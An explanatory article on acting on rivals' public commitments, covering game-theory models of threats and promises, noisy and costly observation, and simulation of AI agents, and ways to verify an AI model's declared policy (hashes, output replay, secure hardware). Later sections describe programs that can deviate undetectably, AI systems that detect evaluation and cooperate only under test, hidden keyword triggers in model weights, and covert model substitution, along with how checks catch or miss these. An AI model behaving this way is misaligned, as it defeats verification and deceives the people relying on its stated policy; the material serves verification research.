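# Acting on a rival's public commitments: conditional policies, verification and mutual prediction

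## What it means to act on a rival's commitment

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices, so that it will follow a stated policy even when it would rather not. The agent may be a person, a company, a government or a computer program. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's move in each situation, such as "sell at $500, but match any lower price a competitor posts". When an agent makes its policy public, its rivals can work out what it will do and choose their own actions accordingly. They can also publish policies that refer to the agent's policy. Economists began studying commitments in the 1950s, with wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence among the main cases, and computer scientists have since extended the work to programs that read one another's code.

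### Grounds for a prediction

Three kinds of evidence help predict what another agent will do: its incentives, its past behaviour, and the policy it has declared or opened to inspection.

To predict an agent's move from its incentives, an observer works out which move would serve the agent best. This requires knowing what the agent wants, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among machines and people, points out that an agent may have reason to misrepresent its wants when its interests conflict with the observer's. Past behaviour helps, but the survey considers it generally implausible that an observer could recover an agent's whole strategy this way, because there are too many possible strategies and nobody observes a strategy directly. A state whose threat of retaliation works never has to retaliate, so its track record also lacks the response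 that its neighbours fear and most need to predict.

A declared policy can cover situations that have not yet arisen, but the agent may be lying or may change its mind when the time comes. A rival deciding whether to believe the declaration therefore still has to consider the agent's incentives and reputation. Much of the theory concerns how an agent can give others reason to believe it.

### Two games

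In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for treating equilibria as predictions. If all the players believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, so they could not all go on believing it.

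Two small games show most of what a commitment can do. In each table Row's payoff stands first and Column's second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Row gains 1 by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if Column defects. The same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 0 when they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

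In Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight:

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each driver's best reply is the opposite of the rival's move. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability one half and has an expected payoff of 1.5, and the two crash one time in four.

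The tables differ only in the payoff for yielding alone, which is −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Chicken. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, uses Chicken to model two countries deciding whether to mobilise over disputed land. The model becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if standing aside while the other country mobilises is a humiliation worse than war.

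### Moving first

Suppose Row locks the steering wheel so that the car can only go straight, and Column sees it happen. Column can now go straight and get 0, or swerve and get 1, so Column swerves and Row gets 3. To choose its best reply, Column no longer has to guess what Row will do. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with Row as the leader and Column as the follower.

Row did better by having fewer options. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) centres on this idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so a show of firmness may not convince him. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000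 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

The commitment has to reach the other side in time. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, where a signature binds the sender at once but the recipient learns of it only on delivery. Both may commit to incompatible terms before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. In Chicken, the equivalent is that both drivers lock their steering wheels and each gets a payoff of 0.

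A player can commit to an action without physically removing the alternatives. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treats a firm commitment as a penalty that the player attaches to every action except the promised one, and asks how large the penalty must be. In the table for Chicken, if Column goes straight, Row loses 1 by going straight too instead of swerving. A fine of more than 1 for swerving therefore makes Row's commitment to go straight effective. With a smaller fine, Row would still prefer to swerve, and a Column who knows the size of the fine can safely keep going.

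### Threats and promises

Unlike locking the wheel, which fixes a course of action, a threat in Schelling's terms fixes a course of reaction. It is therefore a conditional commitment, meaning that the action depends on what the other agent does or is committed to do. Someone who makes a threat pledges that, if a certain event occurs, he will do something he would then plainly prefer not to do. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling prefers to call it a "warning". A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser gives a warning, since calling them is in his interest, but if he says he will shoot, which he would rather not do, he makes a threat.

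A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other party welcomes. *Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes, observes that a threat requires a sacrifice from its maker if it fails to influence the opponent, whereas a promise requires one if it succeeds. Schelling does not insist on a sharp boundary between threats and promises, because a rule with several branches often contains a threat in one branch and a promise in another.

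Both can fail because the other party can look ahead. Suppose that in Chicken, Row announces, "If you go straight, so will I," and Column then moves first, in full view of Row. If Column goes straight anyway, Row can carry out the threat and get 0, or swerve and get 1. Carrying out the threat can no longer change Column's move, so Row swerves, and Column, who expected this, gets 3. The economist Reinhard Selten built this reasoning into a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every later stage that could arise, including stages that would never be reached if the players followed those strategies. The test rules out many equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

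Promises fail in the same way. Myerson considers a Prisoner's Dilemma played exactly twice, in which one player promises to cooperate in the second round if the other cooperates in the first, and to defect otherwise. In his payoffs, the other player would gain 20 by defecting in the first round, but the promised cooperation is worth 30, so the promise would work if the other player believed it. But because the second round is the last, the promiser will gain by defecting then, whatever happened in the first. The other player knows this and so has no reason to believe the promise.

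To be believed, then, an agent must change its own incentives or options where the rival can see. Schelling lists several ways to do this: staking a reputation on the outcome, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. He adds that the terms should leave little room for judgement, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like it to lapse, and any loophole lets that happen. According to the background paper on the economics prize, a commitment that is easy to reverse will not extract large concessions.

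Cheap talk is at the far end. It is an announcement whose maker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it, but it can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability and would be unhappy in a post that did not suit it. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wanted the demanding post whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from what she said.

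"I am going straight" is closer to that second case. A driver in Chicken wants the rival to swerve whatever he intends to do, so the announcement does not distinguish drivers who mean it from drivers who do not. In theory, ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rationality. Yet Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests they should, so how much a bare announcement achieves is partly a question for experiments.

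### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a condition

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no unconditional commitment that works like the locked steering wheel. If Row commits to cooperate, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets −1. If Row commits to defect, Column gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column defects again. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states more generally that no unconditional commitment by one side brings the players to mutual cooperation in this game.

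Now let Row commit to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. This commitment makes Column's move determine Row's, so Column gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Column cooperates, Row does as it said, and each gets 2.

Row needs to bind itself only to the promise to cooperate if Column does, because once Column has cooperated, Row could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. If Column defects, Row wants to defect anyway. Schelling likewise concluded, for a game of this type, that if one party can bind itself not to cheat, the other can safely move first, but if both must move at once, both need enforceable promises. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Nigel Howard's 1971 book with the first study of conditional commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a form where only one player at a time could condition on the other's action. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma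 game* (2019) places Howard's solution among "inverse Stackelberg" games, in which the leader commits to a response rule instead of a move.

Conditions also matter in Chicken, but their effect is different. If Row commits to go straight exactly when Column does, Column compares 0 with 2 and swerves, and so does Row. The mobilisation example works the same way, since one country's pledge to mobilise if and only if the other does keeps both at peace. Retaliation need not be certain, because with the payoffs above, any probability of it over one third makes going straight worth less than 2 to Column. But Row earns 2 under this rule and would earn 3 with a locked wheel, so a leader who can choose freely between them has no selfish reason to pick the conditional rule.

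Conditional commitments are also harder to make. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that this is because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. It supposes that most conditional commitments in use are contracts, which need everyone's consent. One exception is an agreement among US states in which each participating state promises to give its presidential electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

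### What the evidence has to settle

Anyone who wants to act on a rival's policy has to know whether the commitment is real, whether policies that refer to each other produce a definite outcome, and who gains from those policies.

Column was right to swerve only if the wheel was locked. Even a real commitment may be undone. In Schelling's house sale, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and the third party, who otherwise gets nothing, may well accept. Some promises cannot be checked even afterwards. A man who sells his vote in a secret ballot can vote as he likes, so the purchaser may have to make payment depend on who wins the election instead.

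When both sides make conditional commitments, those commitments may not determine what either side does. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) consider two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each commit to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these commitments. If one player commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Similarly, no pair of prices works if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's. The paper's remedy is to let each policy respond to the other policy as written, rather than to the move it produces.

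They illustrate it with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer of known type. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a "tough" one is always aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate and neither spouse gains by switching. With the payoffs above, a spouse who changed to a tough lawyer would get 0 instead of 2. Program games apply the same idea to code, with each player submitting a program that reads the other's.

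Who gains from a commitment differs between the two tables. The conditional promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises both players' payoffs from 0 to 2. The locked wheel in Chicken gives the leader 3 and the follower 1, so each driver has a reason to commit first, which can set off a commitment race. Commitments may also harm people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on markets with few sellers in which offers to match any competitor's price, which seem to favour customers, make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others charge.

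## Theory: what happens when a commitment is seen imperfectly or at a cost

In Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel gains only if the rival sees it. Textbook models of commitment assume that the follower sees the leader's action perfectly and for free. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves but made the follower's view slightly unreliable, and found that the leader's advantage disappeared. Other theorists soon disputed his conclusion, but not his mathematics.

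### Bagwell's example

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, S and C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who studied markets with few firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

| Bagwell's example | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
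| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, since 6 beats 5 and 4 beats 3. The follower's best reply to C is also C, so each gets 4.

If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower does best by copying it. When the leader plays S, the follower gets 2 from S and 1 from C. When the leader plays C, the follower gets 4 from C and 3 from S. The leader therefore plays S, which gives it 5, rather than C, which gives it 4. The leader gets 1 more than when both choose at the same time, and the follower gets 2 less.

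Suppose instead that the follower sees only a signal, which matches the leader's action 99% of the time. The players can then no longer settle on S in a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. If the leader is certain to play S, a signal of C can only be a mistake, so the follower plays S whatever the signal. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower ignores the signal and plays C, and the leader has no reason to switch because S would bring only 3. Both playing C is therefore the only pure equilibrium, and it is the same outcome as without any commitment. The same reasoning holds if the signal is right 999,999 times in a million.

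Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the general result that whenever the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions, the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous-move game. They also note that mutual C is an equilibrium even when the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, because the follower might plan to answer S with C. Subgame perfection, which rules out threats nobody would carry out, eliminates this equilibrium under perfect observation because a follower who has seen S would rather play S. Under noise, the follower never knows for certain which action the leader took, so subgame perfection no longer rules the equilibrium out.

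### A leader who leaves some doubt

Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome the leader wants.

Let ε be the probability that the signal is wrong. The follower gets 1 more by matching the leader's action than by not matching it, so it plays whichever action the leader is more likely to have taken. Suppose the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. The follower then sees C either because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, with probability (1 − ε)ε, or because the leader played C and the signal was right, with probability ε(1 − ε). These probabilities are equal, so a follower who sees C is indifferent and may randomise. A follower who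 sees S is nearly sure that the leader played S, and plays S too.

The leader must also be willing to randomise, so S and C must give the leader the same expected payoff. That happens when the follower answers a signal of C by playing S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). With 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time and the follower answers a signal of C with S about 49% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is then 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation.

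In this equilibrium, the follower heeds the signal because the leader occasionally plays C. If everyone knew the leader to be perfectly reliable, the follower would have no reason to look at the signal, and the leader would then be tempted to exploit this.

Turocy computes three equilibria at 1% noise: the pure one, the mixed one just described, and a second mixed one in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time. The equilibrium in which the leader is likely to play S exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the follower copies the signal and the leader's expected payoff is 4.5.

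The dispute is therefore about which of the three equilibria to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens saw no reason to consider only pure equilibria, and their theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to the leader's preferred outcome. That choice is open to doubt because a leader in that equilibrium is indifferent between S and C, and so has no positive reason to play S 99 times in 100 rather than 90. In Huck and Müller's laboratory experiments, however, experienced players ended up nearer to the leader's outcome than to Bagwell's.

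A leader who makes mistakes need not randomise on purpose for the follower to believe the signal. Suppose that a leader who means to play S plays C by accident 2% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. The follower then sees a correct signal of C in 1.98% of games and a false one in 0.98%, so it does best to believe the signal. Knowing this, the leader means to play S. Real commitments may therefore hold up better than Bagwell's result suggests, since few leaders are so dependable that a rival can dismiss all evidence that they acted differently.

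Whether a commitment outcome survives noisy observation depends on the game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in games with many players, at least one subgame perfect outcome approximately survives small noise, except when the payoffs happen to coincide in special ways. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* shows that this can fail when the payoff to a commitment depends on prices that other agents choose from a continuous range. *Who's on First?* (2024) extends the original pure-equilibrium result to games in which neither player knows for certain who moves first. The pure equilibria of these games give no advantage to the player who is more likely to move first.

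### Paying to look

A similar problem arises when the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but must pay a fee to look. If the leader is certain to play S, the follower has no reason to pay, but if the follower never pays, the leader prefers C. In Bagwell's example, randomising again solves the problem. With a small fee k, the leader plays C with probability k. The follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays S without looking, so the leader expects a payoff of 5 from either action.

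In many standard games, however, a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs identical to those of a game in which nobody can observe the leader, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*. Its examples include markets in which firms compete on quantity or price. Commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational, meaning that they usually choose the better action but sometimes err. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds the opposite in a contest where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy. A mixed equilibrium of that contest preserves the full value of commitment, and the first mover earns more than in the standard contest with perfect observation.

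### Simulation in a trust game

In Bagwell's example the follower would be better off if it could never see the leader's action. Inspection matters more when both sides want it to work. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, considered an agent, such as an AI system with available source code, whose behaviour another player can simulate in advance at a cost. In their story Alice must decide whether to let a company's AI manage her savings. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, continued the work with a similar game, in which Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. Alice's payoff stands first, in thousands of dollars:

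| Trust game | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob gets 100 rather than 20 by betraying an Alice who trusts him. She expects this and walks out, and both get 0.

Alice can now pay a fee c to simulate the robot and learn its move. She trusts it if it would cooperate and walks out otherwise. Always simulating and always cooperating is not an equilibrium, because Alice would save the fee by trusting Bob without simulating, and Bob would then betray her. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise.

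Let p be the probability that Bob submits a robot that betrays. Alice expects 20(1 − p) − 100p if she trusts blindly and 20(1 − p) − c if she simulates. These are equal when 100p = c, so Bob betrays with probability c/100. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than simulating. Bob gets 20 if he cooperates, whether or not she simulates, and expects 100t if he betrays. These are equal when t = 0.2, so Alice trusts blindly with that probability.

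At a fee of 2, Bob betrays 2% of the time, and the expected payoffs are 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob. At a fee of c, Alice's expected payoff is 20 − 1.2c, which is more than the 0 she would get by walking out as long as the fee is below about 16.7. The 2023 paper used different payoffs. Alice and the company each gain 25 if they cooperate, but if the company betrays Alice, she loses 100 and it gains 150. At a fee of 7, the company betrays 7% of the time, Alice simulates five times in six, and the expected payoffs are 16.25 for Alice and 25 for the company.

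When the fee falls, Bob betrays less often, but Alice simulates no more often than before. Bob has to betray just often enough to make simulation worth its fee. Alice has to simulate just often enough to keep Bob indifferent, and the fee does not enter his payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of threshold costs, the simulating player's strategy can stay constant while the simulated player's changes linearly with the cost.

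The old equilibrium also survives. If Bob betrays at least 90% of the time and the fee is 2, the chance of finding a robot worth 20 is worth no more than the fee, so Alice walks out without looking. Simulation makes trust possible if the fee is low enough, but it doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob reach the better equilibrium. A subsidy that left Alice better off for simulating would guarantee it, because she would then always simulate and Bob would do best to cooperate. According to the 2024 paper, Bob probably could not provide this subsidy himself, since Alice would be tempted to keep some of the money and inspect the robot less carefully.

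### Robots that randomise

The 2023 analysis assumes that Alice learns the robot's exact move, including the result of any coin it tosses. But a robot may use randomness that she cannot predict, in which case simulation reveals only the probabilities of its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, learning that a robot plays each move one third of the time would not help Alice choose her move.

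In the trust game, simulation has no benefit if the robot can randomize unpredictably. Bob would do better to submit a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than one that always cooperates, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or about 83%, where trusting the robot gives Alice an expected payoff of exactly 0. She would then pay the simulation fee and gain nothing. She could recover a fee of 2 if the robot cooperated at least 85% of the time, but Bob has no reason to stop there, because she has already paid by the time she decides whether to trust the robot. Alice therefore does not simulate, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

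Kovařík and colleagues proved that this failure is much more general. Their result applies when the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting and always picks a response that no alternative would improve on for both players. In such games, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The simulated player can respond as harshly as possible to every choice but one, then cut the simulator's reward for that one until the simulator gains nothing.

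Alice does better if she can trust the robot partially without the robot being able to tell. In the 2024 paper's example, partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it betrays. Bob can no longer lower the robot's cooperation rate to 83%, because below 75/85, or about 88%, Alice prefers partial to full trust and Bob gets much less. He therefore stops at 88%, which gives Alice an expected 5.9 from trusting the robot.

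In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88% robot and occasionally one that always betrays, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. With a fee of 2, Bob submits the treacherous robot 8% of the time, Alice simulates about 31% of the time, and their expected payoffs are roughly 3.4 and 17.2. Both payoffs are lower than the 17.6 and 20 they got when Alice could predict the robot's exact move, but higher than 0. The paper extends the result to other games with graded levels of trust in which Bob's reward for cooperating under full trust is high enough relative to the other payoffs.

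### Who gains from simulation

The 2023 paper defines generalised trust games as those in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could credibly commit to a single action. Lack of trust in that player is the only obstacle in these games, and simulation removes most of it. If the simulator can learn the other player's exact move at a small enough loss to its own payoff, the game gains an equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones, except in cases that depend on ties between the simulator's best replies.

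When the players' interests are directly opposed, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose each player picks a number between 1 and N, and the simulated player pays the simulator 1 if the numbers match and collects 1 if they do not. The simulated player would like simulation to cost too much to be worth using.

More surprisingly, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it, even when it is free and voluntary. In this example from the 2023 paper Row can simulate Column:

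| Commitment game | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column always prefers L and Row answers with D, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Column expects Row to simulate it before choosing, Column plays R and Row's best answer is U, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria, but subsidizing it removes the first. Chicken works in a similar way. A driver who is sure to find out what the rival will do, and to respond sensibly, gives the rival a reason to lock the steering wheel and drive straight.

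Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners could start a business worth 100 to each, and one of them would then protect their money with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal it, but a wrong guess among the 456,976 possibilities leads to jail, so he does not try and the business goes ahead. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she would refuse the partnership. If she instead picks the password using randomness he cannot predict, simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely, and the money stays safe. The 2024 paper proves that in some games where privacy matters, this weaker kind of simulation leads to better outcomes than simulation that reveals the actual choice.

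In some games, the players profit only if simulation has a cost, but not a prohibitive one. Both papers show that deciding whether simulation helps belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method, although the 2023 paper gives a quick method for games where the cost of simulation is low and there are no coincidences among the payoffs.

### Deviations that nobody can see

Bagwell's follower ignores an accurate signal because it is free to choose after seeing it. Suppose the follower in his example instead handed the decision to a program bound by a written rule to copy a 99% accurate signal. The leader would then expect 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, and would play S. The follower would get about 2, compared with 4 without the program, so it would not want to use one. However, in games where both players gain from reacting to each other's policies, binding the observer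 to a rule could help if the observation gives some information about what the other player will do.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program game in which each program receives an observation that depends on the other program's code. The observation may be the code itself, nothing at all, or something in between, such as which family of AI models the opponent belongs to. Formally, the observation is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted.

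An undetectable deviation is a change in an agent's behaviour that does not affect what the other agent observes. In the paper's definition, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every observation that program might receive and every possible move, the player can substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move on that observation.

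If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria between their programs are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, so reading each other's policies adds no new ones. Suppose one player's move is not a best reply to the other's. That player could substitute a program that looks the same but makes the best reply. The opponent's program would observe the same thing and make the same move, so the player would gain, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. Conversely, two programs that ignore what they observe and always make the same moves can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the ordinary game.

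In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leaves only mutual defection. A program that promises to cooperate with cooperators is useless if a defecting opponent can look exactly like a cooperative one. Duclaux and colleagues also proved a one-sided version: if a single player can deviate undetectably, that player's move must be a best reply in every pure equilibrium. One such player is therefore enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That player defects, and the other will not accept −1 from cooperating when defecting guarantees at least 0.

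The theorem does not apply when players can read each other's code in full. It requires that a player have undetectable deviations, which is possible only if every group of programs that look alike to the opponent contains at least one program for each possible move. When the opponent reads the exact code, each program is in a group of its own, so the condition fails. In the paper's simulations of partial access, cooperation appears once the programs reveal enough about each other.

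The theorem covers only pure equilibria, and the history of Bagwell's result is a reason to think this restriction matters. The definition guarantees a substitute program that makes the desired move on one given observation. But if the opponent randomises between programs, a player may receive any of several observations, and a substitute that does better on one could do worse on another.

Black-box testing is a practical case. Suppose a shop lets a competitor test its pricing program at every price above $400, and the program matches them all. The shop can swap in a version that gives the same answers above $400 but undercuts the competitor at $390, and no further testing in the agreed range would reveal the change. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter opportunism only if the program cannot distinguish real use from a test. They connect this to the worry that AI systems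 may detect when someone is evaluating them. The simulation results for the trust game depend on the same condition, since Alice learns nothing useful from simulating a robot that can detect the simulation and cooperates only there. She also needs to know that the robot she simulated is the one she will deal with, because Bob could give her false source code or change the program afterwards.

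## Technical ways to make a commitment checkable

Anyone who relies on a published policy needs to know that it is the one in use. Suppose a shop announces that a program now sets its prices and will match any lower price a competitor posts. A competitor thinking of cutting its price to $450 may want to know which program the shop has committed to, whether that program is the one setting prices, how it will respond to a price of $450, and whether the shop can get around it, for instance by handing out discount vouchers.

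Each of the usual methods answers only some of these questions:

| Method | Which policy did the owner declare? | Is it running? | What will it do in this case? | Can the owner act by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Yes, once disclosed | No | No | No |
| Replay of recorded inputs | Needs a declared reference | Probably, for the outputs checked | Only for inputs already tried | No |
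| Secure hardware | Yes, as a hash | Yes, if the manufacturer is trustworthy | No | Only where an action needs a key held in the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, as a hash or similar commitment | Yes, for each output proved | Yes, for an exact input proved in advance | No |
| Smart contract | Yes | Yes, if the contract executes the rule | Yes, if the rule is simple | Only for assets inside the contract |
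| Outside audit | Yes | On the days of the audit | For the cases tested | In part |

### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. The shop hashes its program and publishes the result. When the shop later discloses the program, the competitor recomputes the hash, and a match shows that it is the program the shop committed to.

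If the program could only be one of a few hundred, the competitor could hash each candidate and find the match before the shop disclosed anything. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. The competitor should also check that the shop published only one hash, because a shop that published ten could later disclose whichever program suited it.

A hash of a secret program cannot deter or reassure anyone, because the competitor does not know what the program does. A shop that wants its promise to affect the competitor's price must disclose the program straight away, and the hash then makes later changes easy to spot.

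An AI agent is a model that can use software tools, so its policy also depends on which tools it has. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and includes a hash of its tool list. The system refuses access if the current list has a different hash, and checking a certificate takes about a tenth of a millisecond. But for a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner can change the code without changing the hash.

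### Why readable weights are not a readable policy

Anyone who reads the rule "match any lower price" can work out the response to $450 or any other price. A neural network instead converts its input into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, through many layers of arithmetic. No single weight corresponds to a rule about prices, so the competitor usually has to run the network on the $450 case to find out what it will do.

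That shows the response to only one input, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token messages. A network that matched prices of $440 and $460 could still respond differently to $450, or to the same price in a differently worded message. Its owner can also train it to behave differently when a message contains a particular keyword, and that keyword would not be visible in the weights.

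Even an exact copy of a model's weights may not reproduce its reply. Computers round most arithmetic on fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. That can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different replies. A declared policy meant to fix the exact output therefore has to specify the arithmetic, the source of randomness and any hidden instructions as well as the weights.

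### Replaying recorded inputs

Companies that run AI models for others can save money by secretly substituting a smaller or more compressed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. That study compared the general pattern of outputs, whereas a replay check compares individual tokens, so a dishonest provider can change less without being detected.

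Karvonen and colleagues' method relies on how a language model picks each token. The model scores every possible next token, adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number that determines all the noise. The provider generates a reply, and the verifier feeds the prompt and the reply into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scores below the one the trusted copy would have picked. It averages these gaps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. Checking a reply is often three to five times faster than generating it because the verifier can process the whole text at once.

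The researchers tested three models with 2,000 prompts and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest samples, 300 tokens were enough to detect compression to 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The method scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different types of hardware, the method could not reliably detect a small change in one model's randomness setting.

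Zhou calculated how much one can infer from a series of passed tests. If a substitute model gives a detectably different answer to a share p of prompts, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. After 50 passes, one can be 99% confident that p is below about 9%, and after 200, below 2.3%. This assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will face. Someone relying on a threat cares about one rare case, which could easily fall within the remaining 2.3%.

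In Zhou's trials, replay detected about 99% of models with hidden triggers, because adding the trigger had also changed their ordinary answers. Honest models were harder to recognise. Across nine commercial models, repeated answers to the same prompt matched in 98.7% of characters for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The best threshold for telling models apart was 14.6%. Even with the best single measure of similarity, the rates of misses and false alarms totalled about 41%. A rival who retaliated after every failed comparison would often punish an honest party.

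Replay also requires the verifier to have the weights, the full prompt and, for Karvonen and colleagues' token check, the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model have none of these.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the software it loads. The competitor sends a fresh random number, which stops the shop from reusing an old signature. The chip signs that number and the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The competitor then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the shop declared.

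Confidential computing can protect AI models with little loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran AI models with and without the protection on the same machine. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. The protection reduced output by about 1–3% when they configured the software properly, and by 30–40% with standard settings.

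The competitor has to trust the manufacturer instead of the shop. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Chips also differ in what they protect. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data sent between the main processor and the graphics chip, but not the graphics chip's own memory or the direct links between H100s. The later B100 encrypts both.

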